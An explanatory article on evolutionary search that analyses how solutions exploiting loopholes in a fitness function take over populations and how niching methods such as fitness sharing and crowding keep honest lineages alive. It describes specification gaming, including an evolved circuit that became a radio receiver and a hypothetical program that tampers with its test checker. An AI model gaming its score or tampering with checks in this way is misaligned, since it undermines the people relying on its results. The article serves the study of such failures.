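# How niching methods in evolutionary search preserve exploiting and honest lineages

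## Exploits, honest solutions and the tendency of one to take over

Evolutionary algorithms are search methods based on natural selection. They keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, and breed new candidates from the old with small random changes. Engineers and researchers use them to design antennas, circuits, robot gaits and computer programs. Because the search is guided only by the score, a loophole in the scoring can let some candidates score highly without doing what the designer wanted. Niching methods change the algorithm to stop one type of candidate from crowding out the rest. They date from the 1970s and are usually used to find several good solutions in one run. When the score has a loophole, they might also preserve both the candidates that exploit it and those that do what the designer wanted.

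### The loop and the number that drives it

The algorithm repeats four steps. First, it scores every candidate with a fitness function. The search is meant to maximize this score, called the candidate's fitness. Second, it selects parents, often giving fitter candidates better odds. Third, it produces offspring by mutation (small random changes to one parent) or crossover (mixing parts of two). Finally, it replaces some or all of the old population with the offspring.

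The algorithm can favor high scores at two points in this loop, when it chooses parents and when it deletes candidates. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues, 2021) contrasts generational algorithms with steady-state ones. A generational algorithm discards its whole population every round, so a good candidate has a lasting effect only if it breeds, and the algorithm has to favor high scores when it chooses parents. A steady-state algorithm pools parents and offspring and deletes the worst of the pool. A good candidate then survives whether or not it breeds, so the algorithm can choose parents without regard to score. Niching can also act at either point, since fitness sharing changes which candidates become parents and crowding changes which are deleted.

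A fitness function measures a proxy for what the designer wants. If the designer wants a circuit that keeps time, for example, the function measures something simpler that usually goes with keeping time. An exploit is a solution that scores high through a flaw in the fitness function, without doing the intended task. An honest solution gets its score by doing the task. The word "honest" does not imply that the solution has motives.

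In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell a case published in 2002. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to try to wire transistors on a reconfigurable circuit board into a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They left out capacitors to rule out the textbook design. Their fitness function rewarded any measurable output, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness over a sampling window of 2 milliseconds. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but its frequency jumped about on an oscilloscope, and closer analysis showed that it was a radio receiver. The tracks of the circuit board worked as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating the wave itself, as an honest solution would have. Those radio waves happened to be stable enough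 over 2 milliseconds to pass.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed scoring rules from test environments that leave too much unspecified, and they put the radio in the second group. This distinction doesn't affect selection within the loop, because selection uses only one number per candidate and treats a receiver with near-perfect fitness the same as a real oscillator with the same fitness.

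### Two peaks, 1 and 5

A fitness landscape arranges all possible solutions so that similar ones are neighbours, with fitness as height. The simplest landscape with a loophole has two peaks far apart, an honest one with fitness 1 and an exploit with fitness 5. Suppose 99 solutions start on the honest peak and one starts on the exploit. A generational algorithm draws 100 parents with probability proportional to fitness, and every offspring stays on its parent's peak.

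Each exploit then gets, on average, five times as many offspring as each honest solution, so the ratio of exploits to honest solutions grows fivefold per generation. Starting from a ratio of 1 to 99, exploits make up about 5 per cent of the population after one generation, then 20, 56, 86 and 97 per cent after the next four. After the sixth generation, the expected number of honest solutions is below one. The chance of losing the lone exploit in the first draw is under 1 per cent.

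Exploits also take over in a steady-state algorithm, through deletion. Every honest solution ranks below every exploit, so each new exploit replaces an honest solution until none are left.

The fitness gap between 1 and 5 makes one peak take over faster, but one would eventually take over without it. Suppose both peaks have a fitness of 1, each starts with 50 solutions, and selection draws 100 parents at random. An exact 50–50 split comes up only about 8 per cent of the time. If the draw gives 46 honest solutions and 54 exploits, the expected number of honest solutions in the next draw is 46, because nothing in the procedure pulls the split back to 50–50. The split keeps changing at random until one peak is empty, and that peak stays empty because it has no parents. Researchers call this genetic drift. In this simplified version, the chance that the honest solutions take over equals their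 current share of the population.

### TwoMax and the takeover by copies

Theorists have a standard test problem for exactly this situation. TwoMax takes a string of n bits and returns the larger of two counts, the number of ones and the number of zeros:

TwoMax(x) = max(ones in x, zeros in x)

A string of 30 bits with 18 ones scores 18, and so does a string with 18 zeros. The landscape has two equal peaks, the all-ones string and the all-zeros string, which are as far apart as two strings can be. A slope, or "branch", leads up to each peak from the low ground in the middle, where strings have equal numbers of ones and zeros.

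Theorists usually run the (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm on it, where μ (mu) is the population size. The algorithm starts with μ random strings. At each step it picks one parent at random and copies it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n. The offspring replaces the worst member of the population if it scores at least as well. All parents are equally likely to be picked, so the pressure towards high scores is low. Even so, the algorithm almost never ends up with both peaks. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) gives the theorem, adapted from earlier work by Friedrich and colleagues. If μ grows more slowly than n/log n, the probability that the algorithm finds both optima within n^(n−1) steps goes to zero as n grows. Under the same condition, the expected time to find both is at least of order n^n.

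The proof depends on a race that starts when the first optimum appears, say the all-zeros string. A mutation flips no bits with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, about 37 per cent, so this string often produces exact copies of itself. No string scores higher, so each copy enters the population and replaces a worse one. The more copies there are, the more likely the next parent is to be one, so they fill the whole population in roughly μ log μ steps.

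Even if every member of the other branch is a single bit short of all ones, a mutation that fixes that bit has a probability of at most 1/n per step. With μ below the stated limit, the takeover needs far fewer than n steps, so it nearly always finishes before such a mutation occurs. After that, a mutation can reach all ones only by flipping every bit at once, which for a string of 30 bits has a chance of about one in 2 × 10^44 per step.

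Corus and colleagues showed that a larger population does not prevent the loss of a branch in this algorithm. Their theorem covers populations of any polynomial size (n², n¹⁰ or any other fixed power of n), and in these the loss happens much earlier. One of the random starting strings usually has a clear lead over all the others, and its descendants take over before the rest can catch up. One branch dies out while the best score is still close to n/2, where random strings begin, and its return then takes a time exponential in nearly the square root of n.

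This early timing limits the 1-versus-5 arithmetic, which assumes that the population has already found an exploit worth 5. A summit's height has no effect on selection until some member of the population has climbed towards it. Corus and colleagues also analysed a version of TwoMax in which one branch stops at a lower summit. With probability close to one half, the whole population ends up on that branch before it has found the higher peak, and then needs exponential time to escape. If the two slopes look alike near the bottom, the honest peak can win a run outright even though the exploit is worth five times as much. An exploit worth less than the honest solution can also win. In general, one side takes over, and which one depends heavily on chance.

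TwoMax is a toy problem, chosen because people can prove things about it. Its only difficulty is keeping solutions at both peaks in one population. As Corus and colleagues point out, a single hill-climber that restarts from random strings quickly finds both peaks, one after the other.

Changing how parents are chosen can also help. The same researchers proved that the (μ+1) algorithm finds both optima if it always breeds from its worst member and its population is somewhat larger than n. The difference in size between the two groups then follows a fair random walk that starts near zero, so in a large population neither group is likely to die out before both optima are found. However, this seems to delay the loss of one group more than prevent it. A fair walk has no tendency to return to equal group sizes, and once every individual is at an optimum, the drift described above applies again.

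### Niches, and what people wanted them for

A niche is a region of similar solutions that compete mainly with one another. A niching method changes selection or replacement to keep several niches occupied. Each method needs a distance measure to judge similarity. This measure expresses the difference between two solutions as a number, which determines whether they share a niche.

A niching method treats an exploit and an honest solution as different only if its distance measure separates them. For bit strings, the usual measure is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The strings 1100 and 0011 differ in all four positions, so their Hamming distance is 4. A designer who cares only about how many ones a string contains could compare those counts instead. The distance between the two strings would then be 0, and they would share a niche.

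A niching method has to let solutions converge within each region while keeping the regions apart, so diversity alone is not enough. Li, Epitropakis and colleagues (2016), in their survey *Seeking Multiple Solutions*, observe that a population of random points is highly diverse but useless. Sudholt's survey gives another example, in which the (μ+1) algorithm is changed to forbid exact duplicates. This prevents takeover by copies, but the all-zeros string then fills the population with near-copies that contain a single 1, and in small populations the other branch still disappears. Niching methods can also fail. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, compared the known results on TwoMax and found that some niching methods reliably reach both peaks, some do so only with the right settings,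 and one never gets far up either slope.

The people who developed niching methods wanted to find multiple solutions or keep the population diverse, not to study loopholes. Mahfoud (1995), in *Niching methods for genetic algorithms*, described their use as the "location and maintenance of multiple solutions". *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) started from real problems in which users want several optima. According to Li and colleagues, the earliest methods were meant to keep the population diverse so that the search would not get stuck, and the extra optima were a by-product.

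One benefit that Li and colleagues list bears indirectly on exploits. Some considerations, such as how hard a part is to manufacture or maintain, are difficult to write into a fitness function. A person who has several solutions of similar fitness can weigh those considerations afterwards and choose. Li and colleagues thereby acknowledge that fitness is a proxy, but they assume that the peaks are all real solutions, some more convenient than others, and that a person looks at them before choosing. A niching method cannot check whether a peak is a real solution. It protects a niche because the niche is distinct and scores well, and a loophole can meet both conditions.

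### What to count

Coexistence means that exploiting and honest lineages both stay in the population over many generations. A lineage is a chain of parents and offspring, and it counts as exploiting or honest according to what its current members do, so one mutation can change its status. The mix in a single generation is not enough to establish coexistence. In the two-peak run above, the third generation is 56 per cent exploits and 44 per cent honest solutions, but three generations later almost no honest solutions remain.

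Even over a long run, "niching preserved the exploits" can refer to how many different loopholes the population uses, what share of the population exploits any loophole, or whether any honest lineage survives.

The share of solutions that exploit and the number of loopholes in use can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in a population of 100, 97 solutions use the same loophole and 3 are honest, and a niching method changes this to 60 exploits, spread over six loopholes, and 40 honest solutions. The exploiting share has fallen by more than a third, but the number of loopholes in use has risen from one to six. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the designer is more worried about how many solutions exploit or how many loopholes they use. If the 3 honest solutions die out instead, the exploiting share barely changes, from 97 to 100 per cent, but the search loses every parent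 from which it could have bred more honest solutions. On a landscape like TwoMax, mutation would need an astronomical number of steps to bring them back.

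## Fitness sharing divides the population in proportion to score

Fitness sharing lowers the fitness of solutions in crowded regions. As exploits multiply, each one becomes less likely to be chosen as a parent, which gives a rare honest solution a better chance. John Holland introduced the idea, and David Goldberg and Jon Richardson gave it its standard form in 1987. In 1998, Sareni and Krähenbühl called it probably the best-known niching technique.

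### Calculating shared fitness

The method adds one calculation between scoring the population and choosing parents. The designer first picks a distance measure and a radius σ (sigma), beyond which two solutions no longer count as similar. For every pair of solutions at distance d, the algorithm then computes a sharing function:

sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

The function equals 1 for identical solutions and falls to 0 at the radius. The constant α (alpha) sets the shape of the fall. Most users set it to 1, which gives a straight line.

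Next, the algorithm adds up a solution's sharing values with every member of the population, itself included. This sum is the niche count, roughly the number of solutions near the given one, with closer ones counting for more. Finally, the algorithm divides:

shared fitness = fitness / niche count

Suppose the radius is 4, α is 1, and a solution with fitness 10 has one identical twin, one neighbour at distance 2 and another at distance 6. Its niche count is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5, so its shared fitness is 4. The algorithm then draws parents with probability proportional to shared fitness.

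The algorithm has to measure the distance between every pair of solutions in each generation, which means 4,950 pairs for a population of 100. Sareni and Krähenbühl point out that this adds little to the running time when scoring a solution is slow.

### The equilibrium

Suppose the population occupies several peaks, each more than σ from the others, and all the solutions on a peak are identical. A peak with fitness f and n members gives each member a niche count of n and a shared fitness of f/n. Together its n members have a shared fitness of n × f/n = f. The number of members cancels out, so a peak's combined chance of supplying parents depends only on its height. In a population of N, the expected number of solutions on that peak in the next generation is:

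N × f / (sum of the fitnesses of all occupied peaks)

At these numbers every solution in the population has the same shared fitness. In *A Variable Radius Niching Technique for Speciation in Genetic Algorithms*, Gan and Warwick describe sharing as lowering the occupied peaks until they are equally high.

With an honest peak of fitness 1, an exploit peak of fitness 5 and 100 members, the formula gives about 17 honest solutions and 83 exploits. Every member then has a shared fitness of 0.06 (1/16.7 for honest solutions and 5/83.3 for exploits). If chance reduces the honest group to 10, each of its members has a shared fitness of 0.1, against 0.056 for an exploit, and the expected number of honest solutions in the next generation returns to 17, whereas plain selection would not tend to restore the group.

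Sharing limits how far the exploit spreads, but it can speed up the early spread. If the population starts with 99 honest solutions and one exploit, sharing raises exploits to 83 per cent of the population in one generation, compared with 5 per cent under plain selection. This happens because the lone exploit keeps its full fitness of 5, while the 99 honest solutions split a fitness of 1 among them. Real runs are slower because many mutated offspring miss the peak.

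The split also depends on where the scoring scale starts, which is an arbitrary choice. If the designer adds 10 points to every score, the ranking and the gap between the peaks stay the same, but the peaks are now worth 11 and 15, and the expected number of honest solutions rises from 17 to 42.

### When the honest niche gets too small

Each peak gets its own share of the population, so a fitness function with several loopholes leaves less room for honest solutions. With five exploit peaks of fitness 5 and one honest peak of fitness 1, the fitnesses add up to 26, and the expected number of honest solutions in a population of 100 falls to 100/26, or about 4. The exploits make up the other 96, in five groups of about 19. The same rule can favour honest solutions. Five separate honest peaks of fitness 1 would together hold half the population against a single exploit peak of fitness 5.

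Many users raise fitness to a power before dividing it by the niche count, which shrinks the honest niche much further. They do this because plain sharing can leave too little difference between the best peaks and merely good ones. Sareni and Krähenbühl's hardest test function had 32 best peaks of height 5 among several million lower peaks, the tallest of which reached 4.641. Plain sharing gives a peak of 4.641 nearly as many individuals as a peak of 5, and in their runs it found none of the best 32. Raising fitness to the power of 15 gives the higher peak about three times as many individuals as the lower one.

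In the running example, even a fourth power turns fitnesses of 1 and 5 into 1 and 625, which reduces the expected number of honest solutions to 100/626, or 0.16. Sareni and Krähenbühl warn that too high a power lets a few "super-individuals" dominate, and they recommend increasing it gradually. On the hardest function, they held the power steady for 50 generations and then raised it to 15. With a schedule like this, the honest niche would probably survive the early generations and disappear later, because its expected size is already below one when the power reaches 3.

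The honest niche can die out even when its expected number of members is above zero, because the algorithm draws parents at random. If each draw picks an honest parent with probability p, the chance that N draws pick none is (1 − p)^N. The table gives this chance for the three cases, along with the population needed to keep the honest niche for 1,000 generations with 99 per cent probability.

| Case | Expected honest solutions out of 100 | Chance that one generation empties the honest niche | Population needed |
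|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit peak | 16.7 | 1 in 83 million | 64 |
| Five exploit peaks | 3.8 | 2 per cent | 294 |
| One exploit peak, fitness to the fourth power | 0.16 | 85 per cent | about 7,200 |

With a 2 per cent risk in every generation, the honest niche lasts about 50 generations on average. In all three cases, the population must be large enough to contain about 11 honest solutions on average. Mahfoud derived lower bounds of this kind on population size for keeping a fixed number of niches with a chosen probability, and the expected time before a niche disappears.

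Drawing parents less randomly can help. Stochastic universal selection gives every solution a slice of a wheel in proportion to its shared fitness, spins the wheel once, and picks all the parents at equally spaced points around it. If the honest solutions sit next to each other on the wheel and their slices are worth 3.8 parents, they always supply 3 or 4. If their slices are worth only 0.16 of a parent, they still supply none 84 per cent of the time. Sareni and Krähenbühl compared this scheme with two others and found that it kept the groups closest to their proportional sizes. The other two lost peaks in short runs of 30 solutions and 30 generations.

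Crossover also puts small niches at risk. Sareni and Krähenbühl note that parents from different niches often produce poor offspring, called lethals. If 4 of 100 solutions are honest and the algorithm pairs parents at random, an honest parent's partner is an exploit about 97 per cent of the time. Sareni and Krähenbühl therefore recommend pairing similar parents, or using forms of crossover that mix only a little of each.

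### Exploits that still score below the honest peak

So far the exploit has had its full fitness of 5. Most exploits have to develop from something weaker, and under plain selection many would die out before they finished developing. A half-developed exploit with fitness 0.5, among 99 honest solutions with fitness 1, produces on average about half an offspring per generation.

Under sharing, the same newcomer keeps its fitness of 0.5 if it lies outside the honest niche, because its niche count is 1. Each honest solution has a shared fitness of about 0.01, so the newcomer is about 50 times as likely as any one honest solution to supply a given parent, and its expected number of offspring is 33. A newcomer needs a fitness of only about 0.01 to have one expected offspring. Its descendants can improve over many generations until they reach the exploit's full fitness.

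The protection is weaker closer to the honest peak. If the newcomer is half a radius away and α is 1, each of the 99 honest solutions adds 0.5 to its niche count, which becomes 50.5. Dividing its raw fitness of 0.5 by this count gives a shared fitness of about 0.0099, compared with about 0.0101 for an honest solution. In general, a newcomer has about the same shared fitness as an honest solution when its raw fitness, as a fraction of the honest peak's, equals the value of the sharing function at that distance. An exploit that develops through small changes to an honest solution therefore has little protection while its members are still close to the honest niche.

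For the same reason, sharing helps an honest newcomer in a population full of exploits. It also supports unusual solutions that have some fitness but do nothing useful and never will.

### Overlapping niches

The proportional split assumes that the peaks are too far apart to affect each other's niche counts. In *The Nature of Niching*, Horn (1997) studied two overlapping niches and mapped the boundary between little overlap, where both species survive, and heavy overlap, where the better one takes over. He found that sharing can hold a stable mixture even with strong selection and a lot of overlap, but does so less well as the overlap or the fitness gap grows.

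In the running example, the sharing formula determines how far apart the two peaks must be for a rare honest solution to have higher shared fitness than the exploits. Let s be the value of the sharing function at the distance between the peaks, so that s is 0 when the niches do not overlap and 1 when the peaks coincide. In a large population of N exploits, a rare honest solution has a niche count of about s × N and a shared fitness of about 1/(s × N). Each exploit has a shared fitness of about 5/N. The honest solution therefore does better only if s is below 1/5, which means that the peaks must be more than 0.8 of a niche radius apart when α is 1.

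The honest group shrinks steadily as s approaches this limit. In a population of 100, its expected size at equilibrium is 17 when s is 0, 9 when s is 0.1, 5 when s is 0.15 and zero when s is 0.2. The exploit has no such limit, because the higher of two peaks survives any amount of overlap.

The lower of two peaks survives if s is less than its fitness divided by the higher peak's. Two equal peaks can therefore coexist unless they overlap completely. Raising fitness to the fourth power makes coexistence harder, and in the running example it lowers the limit on s from 1/5 to 1/625.

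The radius determines how much the niches overlap, and setting it well requires information that the designer may not have. Gan and Warwick give the usual formula for m peaks in a space of k dimensions, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

σ = √k / (2 × m^(1/k))

The formula assumes that the peaks are evenly spread and at least two radii apart. One radius would be enough if every solution sat exactly on its peak, but populations spread out around their peaks, so solutions from neighbouring groups can come within one radius of each other.

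A designer who doesn't know about a loophole leaves it out of m and chooses a radius that is too large. In two dimensions, two expected peaks give a radius of 0.5, while ten give 0.22. If an exploit lies at distance 0.3 from the honest peak, the larger radius makes s equal to 0.4, and an exploit that scores five times as high as the honest peak eliminates the honest solutions. With the smaller radius, the two peaks don't overlap.

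### Sharing on TwoMax

The proofs about sharing on TwoMax, the test problem with two equal and opposite peaks, cover a different version of the method. The (μ+1) algorithm picks parents at random, but after each offspring it deletes the solution with the lowest shared fitness. It measures distance as the difference in the number of ones and sets the radius to n/2, the smallest that separates the two branches.

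Sudholt reports that with a population of 2, the algorithm fails more than half the time. Either both strings start on the same branch, or they start on different branches but one scores much higher and its offspring displaces the other. Both strings then end up at the same optimum, and the expected time to find the other optimum is at least of order n^(n/2). With 3 or more strings, the algorithm finds both optima in an expected time of at most order μn log n.

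The third string helps because sharing can push it back down the slope. Suppose n is 30, two strings are at the all-zeros optimum, and a third has 5 ones and a score of 25. The third string mutates to produce an offspring with 6 ones and a score of 24. Because the offspring is slightly further from the crowded optimum, its shared fitness is 7.66, compared with 7.65 for its parent, so the algorithm deletes the parent. Repeated steps like this take the string down one branch and over to the other, where it can climb to the all-ones string.

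*Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) compares these results with those for other niching methods. Another form of sharing considers every possible surviving population and keeps the one with the highest total shared fitness. It finds both optima with only 2 strings, but there are too many combinations to check when the population and the batch of offspring are large. Clearing, which gives fitness only to the best few solutions in each niche, also finds both optima, but its proven guarantee requires a population that grows with the square of n.

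The guarantee for 3 strings applies when the algorithm adds one offspring at a time. Sudholt reports that a population of 2 that produces two offspring per step almost always ends up with both strings at the same optimum. With larger batches, the algorithm can also lose an optimum it has already found. Suppose n is again 30, both strings are all zeros, and they produce four more copies and two strings with a single 1. The six copies reduce one another's shared fitness to 3.814, while the two slightly worse strings have 3.816, so the algorithm keeps those two and deletes every copy of the optimum.

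Equal peaks are also the easy case for sharing. Once the algorithm has found two equal peaks, a population of 2 is enough to keep a string on each. If one peak is an exploit worth 5 and the other is an honest solution worth 1, a population of 3 is too small. When a third exploit joins two exploits and one honest solution, each exploit has a shared fitness of 5/3. The honest solution has only 1, so the algorithm deletes it. The honest solution is safe only when six exploits share the fitness of 5, which leaves each with 5/6 and requires a population of at least 6. Sudholt notes that the analysis of sharing depends on absolute fitness values, whereas the guarantee for clearing also holds when the two slopes differ.

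### Splitting the credit for each test

Many fitness functions count how many test cases a solution passes. Implicit sharing, which Horn calls resource sharing, splits the credit for each test equally among the solutions that pass it, and a solution's fitness is the sum of its shares. The designer does not have to choose a distance measure or a radius, because two solutions compete only over the tests that both pass.

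Suppose there are ten tests worth one point each, and 99 honest solutions all pass the same eight. Under implicit sharing, they split those eight points, so each receives 8/99, or about 0.08 points. A single exploit fails those eight tests but passes the other two through a flaw in how they check the answer. No other solution passes those two, so the exploit receives the full 2 points, about 25 times as much as an honest solution. Without sharing, it would score 2 and each honest solution would score 8. With sharing, it spreads until exploits make up 20 per cent of the population. Horn showed that implicit sharing and fitness sharing are identical when niches do not overlap, and both give this 80–20 split.

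The two methods differ when exploits and honest solutions pass some of the same tests. Credit for a shared test adds the same amount to every solution's fitness, so the equilibrium depends only on the tests that one group passes and the other fails. If both groups pass the same seven tests, only honest solutions pass an eighth, and only exploits pass another two, the population settles at about 33 honest solutions and 67 exploits.

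An exploit that passes every test is therefore much more dangerous than one that passes only a few. Suppose a program tampers with the checker and passes all ten tests, while honest solutions pass eight. Each exploit receives the same credit as an honest solution for those eight tests, plus a share of the credit for the other two. Exploits keep this advantage however common they become, so the honest solutions die out. If honest solutions also pass all ten, both groups receive equal credit and which one survives depends on drift.

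Fitness sharing would keep both groups in the first of these cases if its distance measure separated them. If honest solutions scored 8 and exploits scored 10, the population would settle at about 44 honest solutions for every 56 exploits. Under implicit sharing, the designer could add a test that honest solutions pass and the exploit fails. One such test would keep about a third of the population honest, but a program that tampers with the checker may pass the new test too.

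## Crowding makes offspring compete with their parents

Under crowding, each new offspring competes with a similar solution for a place in the population, so most competition stays within a niche. Fitness sharing instead lets a high-scoring exploit take parent slots from honest solutions, however different they are from it.

### From De Jong's crowding to Mahfoud's

In *Analysis of Speciation and Niching in the Multi-Niche Crowding GA*, Cedeño and Vemuri trace the idea to Cavicchio's 1970 preselection method, in which an offspring could replace a parent only if it scored higher. Kenneth De Jong generalised this in 1975. For each offspring, his version draws a few members of the population at random and replaces the one most similar to the offspring. The number drawn is the crowding factor.

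Sareni and Krähenbühl report that De Jong's method makes many replacement errors, which limit its use on landscapes with several peaks. An error occurs when an offspring replaces a member of a different niche. Suppose 100 solutions are spread evenly over ten niches and the crowding factor is 3. About 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), none of the three solutions drawn comes from the offspring's own niche, so the offspring replaces a solution from another niche.

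Mahfoud built a model of crowding to find out why it had worked so poorly for two decades, and redesigned it. His version, deterministic crowding, takes the opponents from the offspring's own family:

1. The algorithm splits the population at random into pairs of parents.
2. It crosses and mutates each pair to produce two offspring.
3. It matches each offspring with one parent. There are two ways to do this, and it picks the one with the smaller sum of distances.
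4. An offspring replaces its matched parent if it scores at least as well. Otherwise the parent stays.

Suppose the parents are 000000 and 111111, and crossover produces 001111 and 110000. Matching 001111 with 000000 and 110000 with 111111 gives distances of 4 and 4, a sum of 8. Matching 110000 with 000000 and 001111 with 111111 gives distances of 2 and 2, a sum of 4, so the algorithm chooses this matching.

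Descriptions of the last step differ. In *Runtime Analysis of Crowding Mechanisms for Multimodal Optimisation*, Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2020) let an offspring win a tie with its parent, while Sareni and Krähenbühl require it to score higher. When exploits and honest solutions both reach a fitness function's maximum score, a lineage can switch between them if offspring win ties, but otherwise it keeps whichever it found first.

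Deterministic crowding needs no niche radius and measures only four distances per pair of parents. For a population of 100, that is 200 distances per generation, compared with 4,950 for fitness sharing.

### Why a distant exploit does not squeeze honest lineages

In the two-peak example, the population starts with 99 honest solutions of fitness 1 and one exploit of fitness 5. Without crossover, every solution produces one offspring per generation, whatever its score, and that offspring can replace only its own parent. If mutation never moves a lineage from one peak to the other, these numbers never change. Fitness sharing would move the same population to about 83 exploits.

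How far the exploit outscores honest solutions doesn't affect the split between exploiting and honest lineages, because the algorithm only checks which of two solutions scores higher. The split would stay the same if the exploit scored 5 million, or if the designer added ten points to every score or raised every score to the fourth power. Unlucky draws also can't eliminate a small honest group, because each lineage has its own place in the population. Even a single honest lineage persists until one of its own offspring outscores it.

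The number of lineages that end up on each peak therefore depends on where they start. Suppose 10 per cent of random starting points lie on a slope that leads up to the exploit. On average, 4 of 40 lineages will climb to it, and the chance that none will is about 1.5 per cent.

On TwoMax the two slopes are equally wide, so each lineage has an even chance of reaching either optimum. Sudholt gives the theorem for a mutation-only version that picks one parent at random per step. The μ lineages evolve independently, and once one has reached an optimum, the chance that the other μ − 1 all reach the same one is 2^(−μ+1). The final population therefore contains both optima with probability at least:

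1 − 2^(−μ+1)

The probability of finding both optima is 1/2 for a population of 2 and about 0.998 for 10. The expected time for every lineage to reach an optimum is at most of order μn log n, the same bound as for fitness sharing. Unlike sharing, deterministic crowding never replaces a parent with a lower-scoring offspring, so if every string starts on the same slope, the population usually doesn't find the other optimum.

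Crowding also blocks some exploits because it keeps a parent over a worse offspring. Fitness sharing can protect a half-developed exploit with fitness 0.5, but under crowding that exploit loses at once to an honest parent with fitness 1. An honest lineage at its peak can therefore reach the exploit only through a mutation that already scores at least as well as the honest solution.

### Lineages that find the exploit keep it

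When such a mutation does occur, the lineage almost never becomes honest again. The exploiting offspring scores 5 and replaces its honest parent. If a later mutation produces an honest solution, that offspring scores 1 and loses to its exploiting parent.

Suppose there are 40 independent honest lineages, and each offspring has a 1 per cent chance of being an exploit. Each lineage has a 0.99^200, or 13 per cent, chance of still being honest after 200 offspring, so on average about 5 lineages remain honest and 35 exploit. The table shows the expected number of honest lineages for other chances and run lengths.

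| Chance of an exploit per offspring | After 50 offspring each | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 39.8 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| 0.1 per cent | 38.0 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| 1 per cent | 24.2 | 5.4 | 0.002 |

Crowding works well against exploits that are hard to find and poorly against easy ones. A larger population helps only a little. If each offspring of an honest lineage has a 1 per cent chance of being an exploit, the number of honest lineages halves every 69 offspring per lineage, so doubling the population keeps the same number honest for only 69 more offspring each.

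Crowding still delays the takeover considerably. If each offspring has a 1 per cent chance of being an exploit, 40 lineages produce the first exploit after about 100 offspring in total, or two or three per lineage. Under plain selection, with a fitness of 1 for honest solutions and 5 for exploits, the expected number of honest solutions would fall below one about five generations later.

Under plain selection, a population full of exploits may descend from a single discovery. With crowding, each lineage has to find the exploit for itself, so the 35 exploiting lineages represent 35 independent discoveries, and their number gives an estimate of how easy the exploit is to find. If 5 of 40 lineages are still honest after 200 offspring each, the chance that an offspring finds the exploit is about 1 per cent, since 0.99^200 is close to 5/40.

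### Crossover can carry an exploit into an honest lineage

Once parents mate, lineages are no longer independent. Suppose each solution has ten genes, and a loophole gives any solution whose first gene is 1 a score of 5. An honest parent, 0000000000, scores 1. It mates with an exploiting parent, 1111111111, and crossover swaps only the first gene. The offspring are 1000000000, which scores 5, and 0111111111, which has lost the exploit and scores at most 1.

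The hybrid 1000000000 differs from the honest parent in one gene and from the exploiting parent in nine, so the algorithm matches it with the honest parent, which it outscores and replaces. The other offspring loses to the exploiting parent, leaving two exploits in the pair. The distance measure should keep competition inside a niche, but here it matches an exploit with an honest solution because they differ only in the gene that makes one of them an exploit.

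If a different swap gives the exploiting offspring most of its other genes from the exploiting parent, the offspring competes with that parent and does not replace the honest one. With these two parents and one random cut point, the honest lineage becomes an exploiting one half the time.

If about half of all such matings have this result, and parents pair at random, one exploit among 100 solutions spreads to more than half the population in about 11 generations and to 99 per cent in about 19. This is slower than plain selection, but the speed doesn't depend on the fitness gap. An exploit worth 1.1 would spread as fast as one worth 5, because the hybrid only has to beat its honest opponent.

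Now suppose the loophole needs all ten genes to be 1, honest solutions need all ten to be 0, and any mixture scores 0. Both hybrids lose to the parents they compete with, so both parents survive. If all ten genes pass together, the offspring are copies of the two parents, and each competes with the parent it copies. Exploiting and honest lineages can therefore coexist even if they mate often, although those matings produce nothing useful.

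Between these extremes, the outcome depends on what share of the genes in which the parents differ belong to the exploit. If more than half do, any offspring that inherits the whole exploit is closer to the exploiting parent, so crossover alone cannot make it compete with the honest parent. This also limits the one-gene exploit in a population with little variety. When 1000000000 mates with 0000000000, the parents differ only in the exploit gene, so their offspring are copies of them and the population stays the same. The fast spread described above requires parents that also differ in many other genes.

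The TwoMax proofs don't cover this, because they use only mutation. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt say they left out crossover because parents from different branches are likely to produce poor offspring. With 30-bit strings, for example, crossing the two optima at the midpoint gives two offspring that score 15 instead of 30. This reasoning applies to the ten-gene exploit but not to the one-gene exploit, whose hybrids score as well as the exploit itself.

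As with fitness sharing, one remedy is to pair similar parents. The method that Cedeño and Vemuri analyse picks one parent at random, draws a small group of candidates, and mates the parent with the candidate most similar to it. If honest solutions resemble one another more than they resemble exploits, an honest parent with ten candidates almost always gets an honest mate when half the population is honest, but only about 40 per cent of the time when 5 per cent is honest.

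### Letting the lower score win sometimes

Mengshoel and Galan divide crowding into a pairing phase, which matches each offspring with a similar solution, and a replacement phase, which decides which of the two stays. Probabilistic crowding changes only the replacement phase. It draws the winner at random in proportion to fitness:

chance that the offspring wins = offspring's fitness / (offspring's fitness + parent's fitness)

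This lets exploiting lineages become honest again. An honest offspring with fitness 1 beats an exploiting parent with fitness 5 one time in six. If mutations from honest to exploiting are as common as mutations back, the honest share of independent lineages settles at about 17 per cent, the same as under fitness sharing. Of 40 lineages, six or seven would be honest at any time in a long run. But if mutations back to honesty are 100 times rarer than mutations to exploiting, the honest share falls to about 0.2 per cent.

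However, probabilistic crowding makes little progress towards an optimum on some problems. On TwoMax with 100 bits, an offspring with 61 ones beats a parent with 60 only 50.4 per cent of the time. Mutation is also more likely to lower the parent's score than raise it, because the parent has 60 ones that could flip and only 40 zeros. The string therefore tends to drift back towards an equal number of ones and zeros. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt proved that, for any population size, the algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time to get significantly closer to an optimum than random search does. Their result also covers other problems on which one step towards an optimum raises fitness by only a limited factor.

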